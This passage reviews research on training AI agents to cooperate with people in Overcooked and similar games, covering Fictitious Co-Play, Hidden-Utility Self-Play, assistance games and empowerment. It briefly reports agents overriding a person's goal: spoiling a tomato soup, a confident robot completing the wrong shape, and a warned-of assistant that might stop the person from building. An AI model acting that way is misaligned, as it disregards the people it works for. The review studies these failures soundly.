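An average score can hide failures that occur only in rare situations. To find such failures, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, adapted the "unit test" from software engineering, a small test of how a program handles unusual inputs. They devised ten kinds of situation in which the right response would be obvious to a person, and built several versions of each. For example, if someone has left a finished soup on a counter, the agent should deliver it. If the agent is blocking a partner who is carrying a soup, it should move aside. If its partner has stopped moving, it should take over the partner's tasks.

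Knott and colleagues trained agents with clones, with hand-written models of a human cook, or with both, and tested them in four new kitchens. The models of a cook planned their next task but also paused and made mistakes, as people do. Unlike the 2019 agents, the new ones had networks with memory, so they could in principle learn during a game what kind of partner they had. None of the agents scored above 65 per cent on the tests.

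It was possible to pass most of the tests. One of the hand-written models, set to play as well as it could, passed 86 per cent of the tests of unusual situations and 95 per cent of those with unusual partners. It also passed 75 per cent of the tests intended to require memory, although it had almost no memory, so passing those tests is weak evidence that an agent has learned anything about its partner.

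The clones did much worse, passing 21 per cent of the tests of unusual situations. A human proxy may therefore resemble people in ordinary play but behave quite unlike them when something unexpected happens.

Knott and colleagues also tried to make agents more robust, in one case by starting training games from positions recorded in games between people. These agents generally scored higher on the tests, including those about unusual partners, even though they had trained with no new partners. Training from a wider range of positions can by itself make an agent look better at handling people. However, the agents' average reward with unfamiliar simulated partners did not rise, and it fell for agents trained with the hand-written models.

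Adding more partners had mixed effects. A population of 20 clones, trained on the same recordings with different seeds, improved both the test scores and the average reward compared with a single clone. A population of 20 hand-written models, which differed from one another much more, usually made no difference or made the agent worse. Knott and colleagues call this result surprising and suspect that so much variety made the task too hard to learn. Larger populations of hand-written models, up to 500, slowly improved all the scores. Models with randomly chosen settings also made better partners than models whose settings were hand-picked to be as different as possible.

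None of these results come from games with people. Knott and colleagues had tried such games first, but people played so differently from one another that only a very large study could have revealed the differences between agents.

### The baseline for later work

Later researchers treated the clone-trained agent as the benchmark to outperform. Strouse and colleagues repeated the comparison with 114 people in their own version of the game, and an agent trained with a clone again did better with people than a self-play agent. They aimed to outperform the clone-trained agent without human data by using Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with partners of varied skill that have stopped learning. Zhao and colleagues reused the 2019 scores with people for the self-play and population-based agents instead of running those games again.

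The advantage of training with a clone depended on having one suited to the kitchen. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) trained agents to work across many kitchens, including unfamiliar ones, and used clones without hand-designed features. Agents trained with these clones did worse with simulated people than self-play agents did. They did better when the human model started as a competent self-play agent and then learned from the recordings, so it did not have to learn the basics of cooking from scarce human data.

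The five layouts are still widely used, although the paper that introduced OvercookedV2, a later version, questions whether they test an agent's response to unfamiliar partners or only to unfamiliar situations. Researchers also still use the 2019 recordings. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained their human proxies on them, using five games per layout for the test proxy, except in Forced Coordination, where they used three.

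## Fictitious Co-Play: frozen partners of varied skill

Training an agent with a clone requires recordings of people, which are expensive to collect and can raise privacy concerns. Strouse and colleagues designed Fictitious Co-Play to work without this data. They expected agents to have difficulty with strangers who might follow a different convention, or be much better or worse at the task than the agent's usual partners. The algorithm therefore builds a partner population that varies in both convention and skill.

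### Making 96 partners from 32 training runs

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play for a billion time steps each, starting every run from a different random seed. Save a copy of each agent, called a checkpoint, every 10 million steps.
2. Keep three checkpoints from each run: the untrained agent from the start, the finished agent from the end, and the one whose reward came closest to half the finished agent's.
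3. Freeze these 96 partners.
4. Train a new agent for another billion steps as a best response to all 96, drawing its partner at random for each game.

The partners have different conventions because they are trained from different seeds. The 32 runs are separate, so their agents are not pushed towards shared habits as they would be if they trained together. Zhang and colleagues saw similar variety in self-play agents that they trained from different seeds across many kitchens. When holding an onion in the bottom-left corner of Coordination Ring, some of these agents went clockwise and others anticlockwise. However, Fictitious Co-Play relies on chance alone to produce such differences.

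The checkpoints supply the range of skill. An untrained partner doesn't know how to cook, and a half-trained one makes soup slowly. These weaker partners require no extra training, because every training run passes through those stages. They have to be frozen because they would soon improve if they kept learning.

The name refers to fictitious self-play, a method that trains agents for competitive games by having them play past versions of their opponents. This keeps an agent from cycling through strategies, learning to beat the latest one while forgetting how to beat earlier ones. In a cooperative game, past versions give the agent practice with weaker partners.

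### Do frozen partners teach an agent to follow?

Strouse and colleagues argue that frozen partners prepare an agent to follow a person's lead. Suppose an agent and its partner keep colliding in Coordination Ring because they walk in opposite directions. If both are learning, either can change direction, and over many games the partner may learn to adapt to the agent. If the partner is frozen, the agent has to change direction itself.

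The argument works best for a partner that acts the same way whatever the agent does. If a frozen partner has learned to step aside when someone blocks its path, the agent can learn to push past it every time. Also, the third of the population that is untrained gives the agent no lead to follow. With one of these partners, the agent will usually score most by walking around it and making the soup alone, if the kitchen allows that.

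An agent can even learn to lead from frozen partners. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained an Overcooked agent with frozen partners, some faster at filling pots and others at serving soup. The agent had an extra action that told its partner which job to do. It learned to give partners more of the job they were faster at, even when it had not met their combination of speeds in training. These partners were also frozen, like those in Fictitious Co-Play, but they obeyed instructions, so giving instructions helped. What an agent learns from a frozen partner therefore depends on how that partner responds to it during the game.

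Strouse and colleagues did not test the effect of freezing separately. Every version of Fictitious Co-Play had frozen partners. The comparison agents that trained together in a group of 32 had partners that were still learning, but those partners also included no past checkpoints.

### What the past checkpoints contribute

To find out which kinds of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained three other versions of the agent. The first trained only with the 32 finished partners. The second trained with all three checkpoints from each run, and its partners also differed in the size of their neural networks and in whether they had memory. The third trained with partners whose networks varied in the same ways, but only with finished ones.

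All versions then played games of 540 steps in the five kitchens with three sets of test partners: a human proxy, 60 self-play agents at various stages of training, and a few untrained agents. The test agents came from seeds not used in training. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game.

| Test partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Finished partners only | With varied networks | Varied networks, finished partners only |
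|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without past checkpoints among its training partners, the agent's score with the human proxy fell by more than half. Varying the partners' networks made up some of this loss but did not improve the score when the checkpoints were included.

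Removing the checkpoints also shrank the population from 96 partners to 32, which might seem to explain the drop. Another experiment makes this unlikely. Strouse and colleagues varied the number of self-play runs, keeping the checkpoints, and measured the score with the human proxy:

| Self-play runs | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soups delivered | 8.4 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.8 |

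An agent trained with only 12 partners of varied skill from four training runs delivered 8.4 soups, while the agent trained with 32 finished partners from many runs delivered 4.7. This suggests that most of the benefit came from meeting weaker partners, and less from meeting many different conventions.

The largest drop in the first table, from 8.6 soups to 1.0 with untrained partners, provides the least evidence about how agents handle unfamiliar partners. A third of the full training population consisted of untrained agents, so the test partners were new individuals of a familiar kind. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the high score unsurprising, and were more struck by how badly the other agents did. An agent that has only worked with experts apparently cannot cope when its partner contributes nothing. The 60 self-play agents were also of a familiar kind, since they came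 from the same three stages of training.

The human proxy is a harder test because it learned from recordings of people. With this partner, Fictitious Co-Play beat an agent that had trained with another clone of human play. The two clones shared only five recorded games per kitchen, so an agent trained with a better clone might have done better.

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2019 study, discussed this trade-off in the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2021. An agent trained with a human model could in theory use the quirks of human play to work more efficiently, but a Fictitious Co-Play agent will not learn them. Shah suggests developers could combine the approaches by training an agent broadly first and then tuning it for its actual task. Strouse and colleagues also propose combining varied partners with human-like ones.

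### The study with people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with a different type of agent each time. The agents had been trained in five ways: self-play, training together in a group of 32, training with a clone, Fictitious Co-Play, and Fictitious Co-Play with finished partners only. After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly.

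Participants earned 10 cents for each soup the team served. Their average bonus was $6.74, which equals about 67 soups over the 20 games, or 3.4 a game across all the agents.

Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups overall than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 for each comparison). In each kitchen, they did about as well as the others or better. Training with past checkpoints again made a large difference, as the agent trained only with finished partners scored significantly lower (p < 0.001).

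People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, but the evidence for some of these preferences is weaker. The preference over the clone-trained agent was barely significant (p = 0.047), and in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, participants sometimes preferred other agents. Preference did not simply follow the score. People preferred the clone-trained agent to the one trained in a group (p = 0.003), although teams with those two agents did not differ significantly in soups delivered.

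To help explain the scores, Strouse and colleagues measured how often each player moved. People spent most of their time standing still. Agents that train only with skilled partners rarely encounter this behaviour, but training with the Fictitious Co-Play partners or with human clones had prepared agents for it. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved in 35 per cent of time steps, and it moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. Strouse and colleagues suggest that it moved more because there were fewer collisions. Another possible reason is that the agent did more of the fetching and carrying while the person stood still.

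In kitchens with two pots, the researchers also measured how evenly players used them, on a scale from 0 (both used equally) to 1 (only one used). The Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 0.11, close to people's 0.14. A score of 0.11 means it used one pot about 55.5 per cent of the time. The other agents strongly favoured one pot, which wasted time when a person was filling the other.

### Adapting during a game, or playing the same way with everyone

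An agent that uses the pots evenly has not necessarily learned anything about its partner. A cook who always adds to whichever pot needs an ingredient will use both pots with any partner. Similarly, a cook who always steps around obstacles will avoid most collisions without learning where a particular partner likes to walk. Such a policy reacts to the state of the kitchen and could work equally well with many partners.

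The agent could in principle have adapted to its partner during a game, because its network had memory and received its own last action and reward. But the study reports totals and averages over whole games. It does not compare the agent's play early and late in a game, or check whether the agent acts differently in the same position after playing with different people.

The participants' comments do not settle the matter, because Strouse and colleagues quote them without saying which agents they describe. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved. Another described partners who chose a role and kept to it, which left the participant free to take the other. This participant found that the most efficient way to work, but the person was adapting to the agent.

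*Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers a theoretical reason why an agent might do well in Overcooked without learning about its partner. The paper groups partner policies together if exactly the same responses are best for each of them. An agent then only needs to know which group its partner belongs to. If all the partners fall into one group, the agent doesn't need to know anything about its partner beforehand.

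Lauffer and colleagues computed these groups for short versions of the game. In a version of Coordination Ring, two cooks had 11 steps to get an onion and a tomato into the same pot. There was only one group, even though the cooks could split up the ingredients and walk around the kitchen in different ways, because each could see the whole kitchen and respond to what the other did. In another kitchen, the onion had to go into the pot exactly one step after the tomato. There were two groups, depending on who took which ingredient. When the pot blocked the cooks' view of each other, there were six, because they also had to agree on the timing in advance.

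Lauffer and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge of a partner matters in Overcooked only when both players must choose between incompatible plans at the same time. They suggest that Strouse and colleagues could train an agent to work fairly well with people without human data because such moments are rare.

This explanation covers differences in convention better than differences in skill. In the Coordination Ring analysis, Lauffer and colleagues considered only partners who would play optimally from any position, even after a mistake, so they left out slow or confused partners. Yet unskilled partners made the most difference to Fictitious Co-Play. Together, the results suggest that an agent in these kitchens can handle most conventions by watching and reacting, if it has also practised with partners who make mistakes or do nothing.

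Past checkpoints might also help because weak partners leave objects in odd places and stand where an expert would not, so the agent trains in a wider range of situations. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) attributes most failures with new partners in the original game to poor state coverage.

### Evidence from similar agents

Other experiments show that training with frozen partners can produce adaptation during a game. Mon-Williams and colleagues switched partners halfway through games of 600 steps, replacing one who was quick at filling pots with one who was quick at serving. Soup production slowed at the switch, then sped up again as the agent reassigned the work. This agent had trained with such switches in about half its games. In a separate test without switches, an agent without memory did worse than an agent with memory.

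Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to estimate a partner's speed at each job from the agent's internal memory. Its estimates improved as the game went on and were most accurate for the agent that could assign jobs to varied partners. When that agent could not assign jobs, its memory held much less information about the partner, even less than the memory of an agent trained with a single partner. A Fictitious Co-Play agent cannot assign jobs either, so varied partners and a network with memory do not guarantee that it will keep track of its partner's abilities.

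Zhang and colleagues provide evidence from a method closer to Fictitious Co-Play. They trained an agent across many kitchens with six self-play partners at early, middle and late stages of training, and also trained it to predict the next state of the game. A classifier predicted the partner's stage from the agent's memory with above-chance accuracy that rose during the game. It could not do this for a self-play agent trained across many kitchens without such partners. When people played, those classified as late-stage reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the classifications matched reported experience only loosely.

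The agent also acted on this information in at least one position in Coordination Ring. It usually put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but with a less trained partner it tended to turn to the other pot, where one more onion would complete a soup. Because the position was the same, the difference probably came from what the agent remembered of the game. This is much better evidence of adaptation than an even use of the pots, but it comes from an example agent in one position, and the agent had trained with varied kitchens and a prediction task that Fictitious Co-Play does not include.

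### Limits of the method

The original experiment used 32 billion steps to build the partners and another billion to train the agent. In a bachelor's thesis, *Fictional Co-Play for Human-Agent Collaboration*, Ordonez (2022) tried a simplified version with about 25 million steps in total, less than a thousandth of the original number. Ordonez used one kitchen, Cramped Room, and tested the agent only with a human proxy. The agent scored slightly higher than the self-play and population-based agents from 2019 and lower than the clone-trained one, but its results varied a great deal between seeds.

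Ordonez's agent had no memory, and the thesis recommends adding it so that the agent can learn to adapt to its partner instead of looking for one general strategy. The gain might have been small because the agent lacked memory, because training was short or because the partners varied too little, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Strouse and colleagues list several limits of their work. Researchers have to choose the partners by hand, which takes time and may build their assumptions into the agent. In these kitchens, populations from more than thirty-two runs brought little further gain, but a more complex game might need an unrealistic number of runs to represent all the sensible strategies. They also tested the method in only one game.

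The method also requires a reward that the developers know and fix in advance. Every partner was trained, fully or partly, to maximise the same score. The agent therefore practises with partners who are bad at making soup, but not with partners who want something else. A person might prefer to keep one pot free or to do all the serving, even if the team loses a few points. Training gives the agent no incentive to respect such a preference unless doing so raises the score.

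Strouse and colleagues state that the agent's policy is not guaranteed to match its partner's preferences, intentions or welfare. The agent might also help a partner who intends to harm others. They suggest using data on human preferences to tune and screen agents before release, which raises the question of whose preferences should count.

Researchers still save partners at several stages of training. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, for example, tests agents with early, intermediate and final checkpoints. Newer methods now rank above Fictitious Co-Play. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study with people, their agent scored significantly higher than the Fictitious Co-Play agent and four others.

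## Hidden-Utility Self-Play: partners who want something other than points

A Fictitious Co-Play agent never practises with partners who want something other than points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) showed how this can cause problems in an Overcooked kitchen called Distant Tomato. Players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Both soups earn 20 points, but the tomatoes are further away, so onion soup is the quicker way to score. A soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns nothing.

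All the partners in the Fictitious Co-Play population learned to make only onion soup, and so did the agent. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and spoiled it. The person was cooking competently but preferred tomatoes. The population had no partners with that kind of preference, so Yu and colleagues developed Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which trains some partners to pursue preferences of their own.

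### How the partners get their preferences

The method has five steps:

1. List the game events that a person might care about, such as picking up a tomato, putting an onion in a pot or delivering a soup. Draw a random weight for each event. A partner's hidden reward is the weighted sum of the events in a game.
2. Train each partner to maximise its hidden reward, alongside a teammate that learns at the same time to maximise the ordinary score. Keep the partner and discard the teammate.
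3. Remove partners that behave alike. Yu and colleagues trained 36 for each kitchen and kept 18.
4. Add 18 partners that seek the ordinary score, taken from early, middle and late stages of training.
5. Freeze all 36 and train the final agent with them, drawing partners at random. The agent earns the ordinary score.

To compare partners in step 3, the researchers counted how often each event happened in their games. The difference between partners i and j is

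D(i, j) = Σₖ |nᵢₖ − nⱼₖ| / mₖ,

where nᵢₖ is the average number of times event k happens in a game with partner i, and mₖ is the highest such average for any partner. Dividing by mₖ stops frequent events from drowning out rare ones. The algorithm starts with one partner picked at random, then repeatedly adds whichever partner differs most, in total, from those it already has.

Yu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward would lead a partner to play that way. The proof constructs a reward that makes the partner's most likely actions the most valuable ones in each situation. It does not cover people who change how they play in response to the other player. The proof can also set a separate reward for every action in every situation, which allows far more preferences than weights on a dozen events can express.

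### A partner who likes placing tomatoes

Suppose the random draw gives a partner a weight of −10 for putting an onion in a pot, +10 for putting in a tomato, −10 for delivering a soup, 1 for each point the team scores, and 0 for everything else. All these values were possible in Distant Tomato. The table shows the partner's hidden reward for one soup, counting only its own actions and the team's points.

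| What happens | Partner's hidden reward | Team's points |
|---|---|---|
| Partner adds three tomatoes, teammate delivers | 30 + 20 = 50 | 20 |
| Partner adds three tomatoes and delivers | 30 − 10 + 20 = 40 | 20 |
| Partner adds three onions, teammate delivers | −30 + 20 = −10 | 20 |
| Partner adds two tomatoes, teammate adds an onion | 20 | 0 |
| Partner adds two tomatoes, teammate adds a third and delivers | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 |

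This partner does best by filling pots with tomatoes and leaving the deliveries to its teammate. An agent training with it will often find two tomatoes in a pot. Adding an onion then earns the team nothing, while adding a tomato leads to 20 points, so the agent has a reason to learn to finish the tomato soup.

The values that Yu and colleagues allowed for Distant Tomato give 34,992 possible combinations of weights, and they tried 36. The partners therefore depend heavily on which values the developers choose to allow. For example, the weight for picking up an onion could be −5, 0 or 5, but the weight for picking up a tomato could only be 0, 10 or 20, which made partners more likely to like tomatoes than to dislike them.

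### Tests with simulated partners

Yu and colleagues compared their agent with three others. One was trained with Fictitious Co-Play, one with the maximum-entropy method of Zhao and colleagues, and one with a method called Trajectory Diversity. The last two methods reward training partners for behaving differently from one another while they seek the ordinary score. Every agent trained with 36 partners and had a memory of the current game.

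The test partners included scripted cooks with strong habits, such as putting onions on every counter. In the Distant Tomato kitchen, one script only put tomatoes in pots. The hidden-utility agent averaged 278 points with this cook, while the other three agents averaged between 16 and 23. Across ten pairings of scripts and kitchens, the hidden-utility agent had the highest average in eight and was within five points of the best in the other two.

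The tomato script was a new partner, but the training rewards had already covered its preference. The agent also received bonuses beyond the game's points. Developers often add small bonuses for useful steps because an agent that earns points only for finished soups learns slowly. In Distant Tomato, these included 10 points for fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes and still had room, and 5 for a suitable tomato placement. The bonuses shrank to half their value during training, whereas in the other kitchens they shrank to zero.

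The comparison agents seem to have trained with the same bonuses, so the bonuses alone cannot explain the gap. An agent whose partners hardly ever start a tomato soup has few chances to earn a bonus for helping with one. The result is therefore evidence that partners with unusual preferences are useful in training, but it does not show that the agent would have learned to help them from the game's points alone.

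Paired with clones of human players, the new agent did better than the other agents only in Asymmetric Advantages. Yu and colleagues point out that the clones divide the work in fewer ways than people do, which limits what this test can reveal.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether removing similar partners helped. When they kept all 36 hidden-reward partners alongside the 18 score-seeking ones, the agent's score with clones fell from about 160 to 139 in Coordination Ring and from about 107 to 84 in Counter Circuit. They attribute the drop to the similar partners. However, an agent trained with the same 36 hidden-reward partners and no score-seeking ones scored 158 and 97, so similar partners alone don't explain the drop. The mix of partners may matter as much as their variety.

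### Sixty volunteers in five kitchens

Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers, over 90 per cent of whom had never played Overcooked, and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. The kitchens were Distant Tomato, three of the 2019 layouts, and Many Orders, which has three pots and three recipes. The volunteers first played freely with all four agents and ranked them by how helpful they were. They then played 24 games, trying to score as many points as possible. The researchers slowed the agents down because people in earlier trials had felt uncomfortable with much faster partners and could contribute little.

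The table shows average scores in the second stage, combining both starting positions.

| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | Trajectory Diversity | Hidden-utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

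The hidden-utility agent's clearest gains were in Many Orders and Counter Circuit. In Many Orders, it collected 5.6 soups a game from the middle pot, while no other agent averaged more than about two. In Counter Circuit, it passed onions over the central counter more often, although Yu and colleagues note on their project page that it tended to leave its position at the bottom of the kitchen after passing three onions.

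These gains may have little to do with accommodating partners' preferences. Using a third pot and passing onions over a counter are efficient whatever the partner prefers. Partners with odd habits probably also put the agent in situations that score-seeking partners rarely create, and training on this wider range of situations could explain much of the improvement.

In Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated the method, the hidden-utility agent had the lowest average score of the four agents, though the difference was small compared with the variation between games. Yet participants commonly agreed that it was the best partner. It correctly added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times a game, which no other agent did, and it spoiled about half as many tomato soups as the others. When people preferred onions, it scored 340, close to Fictitious Co-Play's 344. Its lower overall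 score may partly reflect people making more tomato soup because their partner ruined it less often.

The volunteers preferred the hidden-utility agent in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked the maximum-entropy agent higher. This is surprising, because they described the hidden-utility agent as the only one that made way when two players blocked each other. With 12 people per kitchen, however, one person reversing their ranking of two agents would shift the margin between them by 17 percentage points.

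Later results with people were also mixed. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) compared five training methods in a separate human evaluation. Hidden-Utility Self-Play came first in one kitchen but third in a ring-shaped one, behind the maximum-entropy method and Fictitious Co-Play.

### Why an agent that seeks points gives way

The final agent never receives its partner's hidden reward. It finishes a tomato soup instead of adding an onion because only the tomato soup earns points. The agent gives up nothing by helping, so it isn't deferring to its partner.

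An agent that seeks points will serve the person if the person will not change course and the agent cannot score as well without their cooperation. Both are true when a pot already has two tomatoes in it, because the agent cannot take them out and only another tomato will make the soup worth anything.

The agent's and the partner's interests can also differ in the worked example. The partner likes placing tomatoes, so it receives a reward of 50 if it adds all three itself and 40 if the agent adds the third. The team earns 20 points either way, but an agent seeking points has a reason to add the third tomato if doing so would finish the soup sooner.

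The conflict grows when the agent can score without the person. Suppose someone is making tomato soup in one pot and wants tomato soup in the second pot too. Onion soup is quicker, so an agent that seeks points will fill the second pot with onions. The extra rewards in Distant Tomato encouraged this by taking away 15 points, later falling to 7.5, whenever the agent put a tomato in an empty pot. The agent therefore learned to add tomatoes to a tomato soup already under way, but not to start one.

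In many kitchens, the agent's reasons may not matter as long as people get the help they want, and the volunteers' rankings support this. But an agent that recognises what someone is trying to do can use this knowledge either to help them or to work around them, depending on the reward. A direct test would give participants a private goal that lowers the score, such as keeping one pot empty, and count how often the agent respects it.

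Better recognition of preferences does not remove this problem. *CooT* uses hidden-reward partners to train an agent that draws on earlier games with a partner to refine its behaviour in later ones. People found it more adaptive than the agents it was compared with. But CooT learns by copying best responses that maximise the shared score, so its training too gives it no separate incentive to honour a preference that lowers that score.

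### Making the person's goal the objective

An assistance game rewards the agent for achieving what the person wants. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game in which a person and an assistant share a reward that depends on a goal θ, which only the person knows at first. The assistant maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ),

where sₜ is the situation at time t, aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the actions of the person and the assistant, and γ gives later rewards less weight if it is below 1. In Hidden-Utility Self-Play, a partner's preferences affect how the partner acts but not what the agent earns. In an assistance game, they determine what both players earn. An assistant that received the hidden reward in the tomato example would leave the third tomato to its partner.

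Laidlaw and colleagues applied the idea to building houses in a version of Minecraft. The person sees a blueprint of the house, and the assistant has to work out the design from what the person builds. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. Each correct step earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. In the researchers' algorithm, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the design and the person's next actions, and a separate planning step uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

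In one study, 16 people each built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

AssistanceZero also responded to corrections. When a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them, because the correction was evidence about the goal it was trying to reach. It had learned this by training on many different designs but with only one model of human play, which combined recordings of five people with planning. Varied goals, rather than varied partners, gave it a reason to pay attention to the person.

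Small changes to the reward can undo this. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant only for its own building actions, and warn that it might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

### When the assistant is confident and wrong

An assistant that tries to achieve a person's goal can still override them if it is wrong about what that goal is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot building one of two shapes. They have stacked two blocks, and each will place one more. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

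Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts with a belief of only b = 0.25 that this is the goal. The person places a block at the side. Someone who wants A would always do this, but someone who wants B could place either block first and would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the robot's new belief in A is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b) = 0.40.

The robot still rates B as more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes B. If the person instead places a block on top, the robot puts its own at the side and again completes B. Whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third, the person has no move that prevents the mistake.

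Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. A person who wanted B could have made that clear by placing a block on top, so a block at the side signals A. The robot can then build the right shape whatever it believed at first. The solution works in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce the reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested it only in calculations with this example. A person who wanted B but happened to place the side block first would mislead the robot.

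### Preserving the person's control

Some researchers avoid guessing the person's goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed rewarding an assistant for increasing a person's ability to control their surroundings, or "human empowerment". *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures this by how strongly the person's current action affects what happens later, and applies it to Overcooked. In the Coordination Ring layout, the agent followed a simulated cook to an empty pot and added an onion there, even though another pot was nearly full. An agent that sought points would have had good reason to fill the other pot first. Following the cook is closer to deference than finishing a tomato soup is, although the experiment included no people.

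Empowerment can also conflict with what a person wants, because many worthwhile choices reduce later options. The same paper gives the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday after deciding to have a child. Empowering one person may also harm others. In simulations, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found 106 layouts in which an assistant that empowered its user reduced a bystander's control. Rewarding the assistant for empowering both helped the bystander in about half of these layouts but lowered the user's reward overall.

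Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used empowerment to train a coding assistant. They selected stretches of human-written code that a language model could easily predict. The assistant learned to write these stretches and to stop where the next choice was less obvious, leaving it to the programmer. In a study, 18 participants preferred the assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often.

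People can also tell an agent directly what they want it to do. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained an Overcooked agent with random reward weights on its own actions, then let players set those weights. For example, a player could encourage the agent to deliver soups or discourage it from doing so. Each delivery earns the team 1 point, and the "discourage" setting takes 1 point from the agent if it makes the delivery itself. The agent then gains nothing by serving a soup but still gains a point when the person does, so someone who enjoys serving can keep that job. Participants found the agent more effective and more enjoyable to play with when they could control it this way.

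## Generating more varied partners: CoMeDi, GAMMA and GOAT

Hidden-Utility Self-Play works only if developers can list the events that a partner might care about. Fictitious Co-Play needs no such list, but it leaves its partners' conventions to chance, and different random seeds often lead to the same convention. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game where two players score by meeting at any of four landmarks. They trained five populations of four self-play agents, each agent from a different seed. One population covered all four landmarks, three populations covered three, and in the fifth all four agents chose the same landmark. The populations covered 2.8 landmarks on average, about as many as four agents picking at random would cover.

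Changing the random seed produces even less variety when one convention is easier to find than the others. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) shows this with a game in which two players each choose left or right three times without seeing each other's choices. They score if the first player starts left and the second player ends left, which happens in a quarter of random games. They can also score with one exact sequence of six choices, which comes up in one random game in 64. Agents learn from the rewards they happen to find, so self-play typically settles on the easy convention, and more seeds mostly add copies of it.

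### Rewarding partners for acting differently

One remedy is to give the partners a bonus for variety while they train. In Maximum Entropy Population-based training, the method of Zhao and colleagues, the bonus depends on the population's average policy. For each situation, the algorithm averages the partners' probabilities of taking each action a to get π̄(a), then computes the entropy

H(π̄) = −Σₐ π̄(a) log π̄(a).

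The entropy is zero if every partner always takes the same action, and highest if all actions are equally common across the population. In the left-right game, two partners who both go left earn no bonus, while one who goes left and one who goes right earn log 2. However, two partners who each choose by tossing a coin also earn log 2. The bonus therefore rewards random play as well as different conventions, and one of the cooks trained with it dropped onions in random places.

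Zhao and colleagues also had the agent train more often with the partners it scored worst with, so that it could not raise its average by concentrating on the easy ones. With five partners and the simplest weighting, it plays with the hardest partner in a third of its games and the easiest in one game in 15. With a human proxy, this agent outscored a Fictitious Co-Play agent in all five of the 2019 kitchens, although its partners came from half as many training runs. With people, it had the highest average score of the methods compared, about level with pairs of people.

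Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put even more emphasis on difficult partners in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. They point out that an agent's average score can rise while it still fails with particular partners. Their method keeps adding strategies to the population and trains each new one to work with the partners that other strategies fail with. In a study with 130 people, participants preferred their agent to earlier ones on several measures.

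Giving more weight to difficult partners does not help if every partner in the population follows the same convention. A bonus for acting differently does not guarantee different conventions either, because two cooks can earn it just by taking different routes to the same pot.

### Conventions that fail with one another

CoMeDi, the algorithm of Sarkar and colleagues, uses the score to measure how different two conventions are. If players from two conventions score badly together, the conventions are different in a way that matters. CoMeDi builds its population one convention at a time, starting with ordinary self-play. Each later convention π is trained to maximise

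S(π, π) − α S(π, π*) + β M(π, π*).

S(π, π) is π's score with a copy of itself, and S(π, π*) is its score with π*, the earlier convention it works best with. The weights α and β are adjustable, and M is a safeguard against sabotage.

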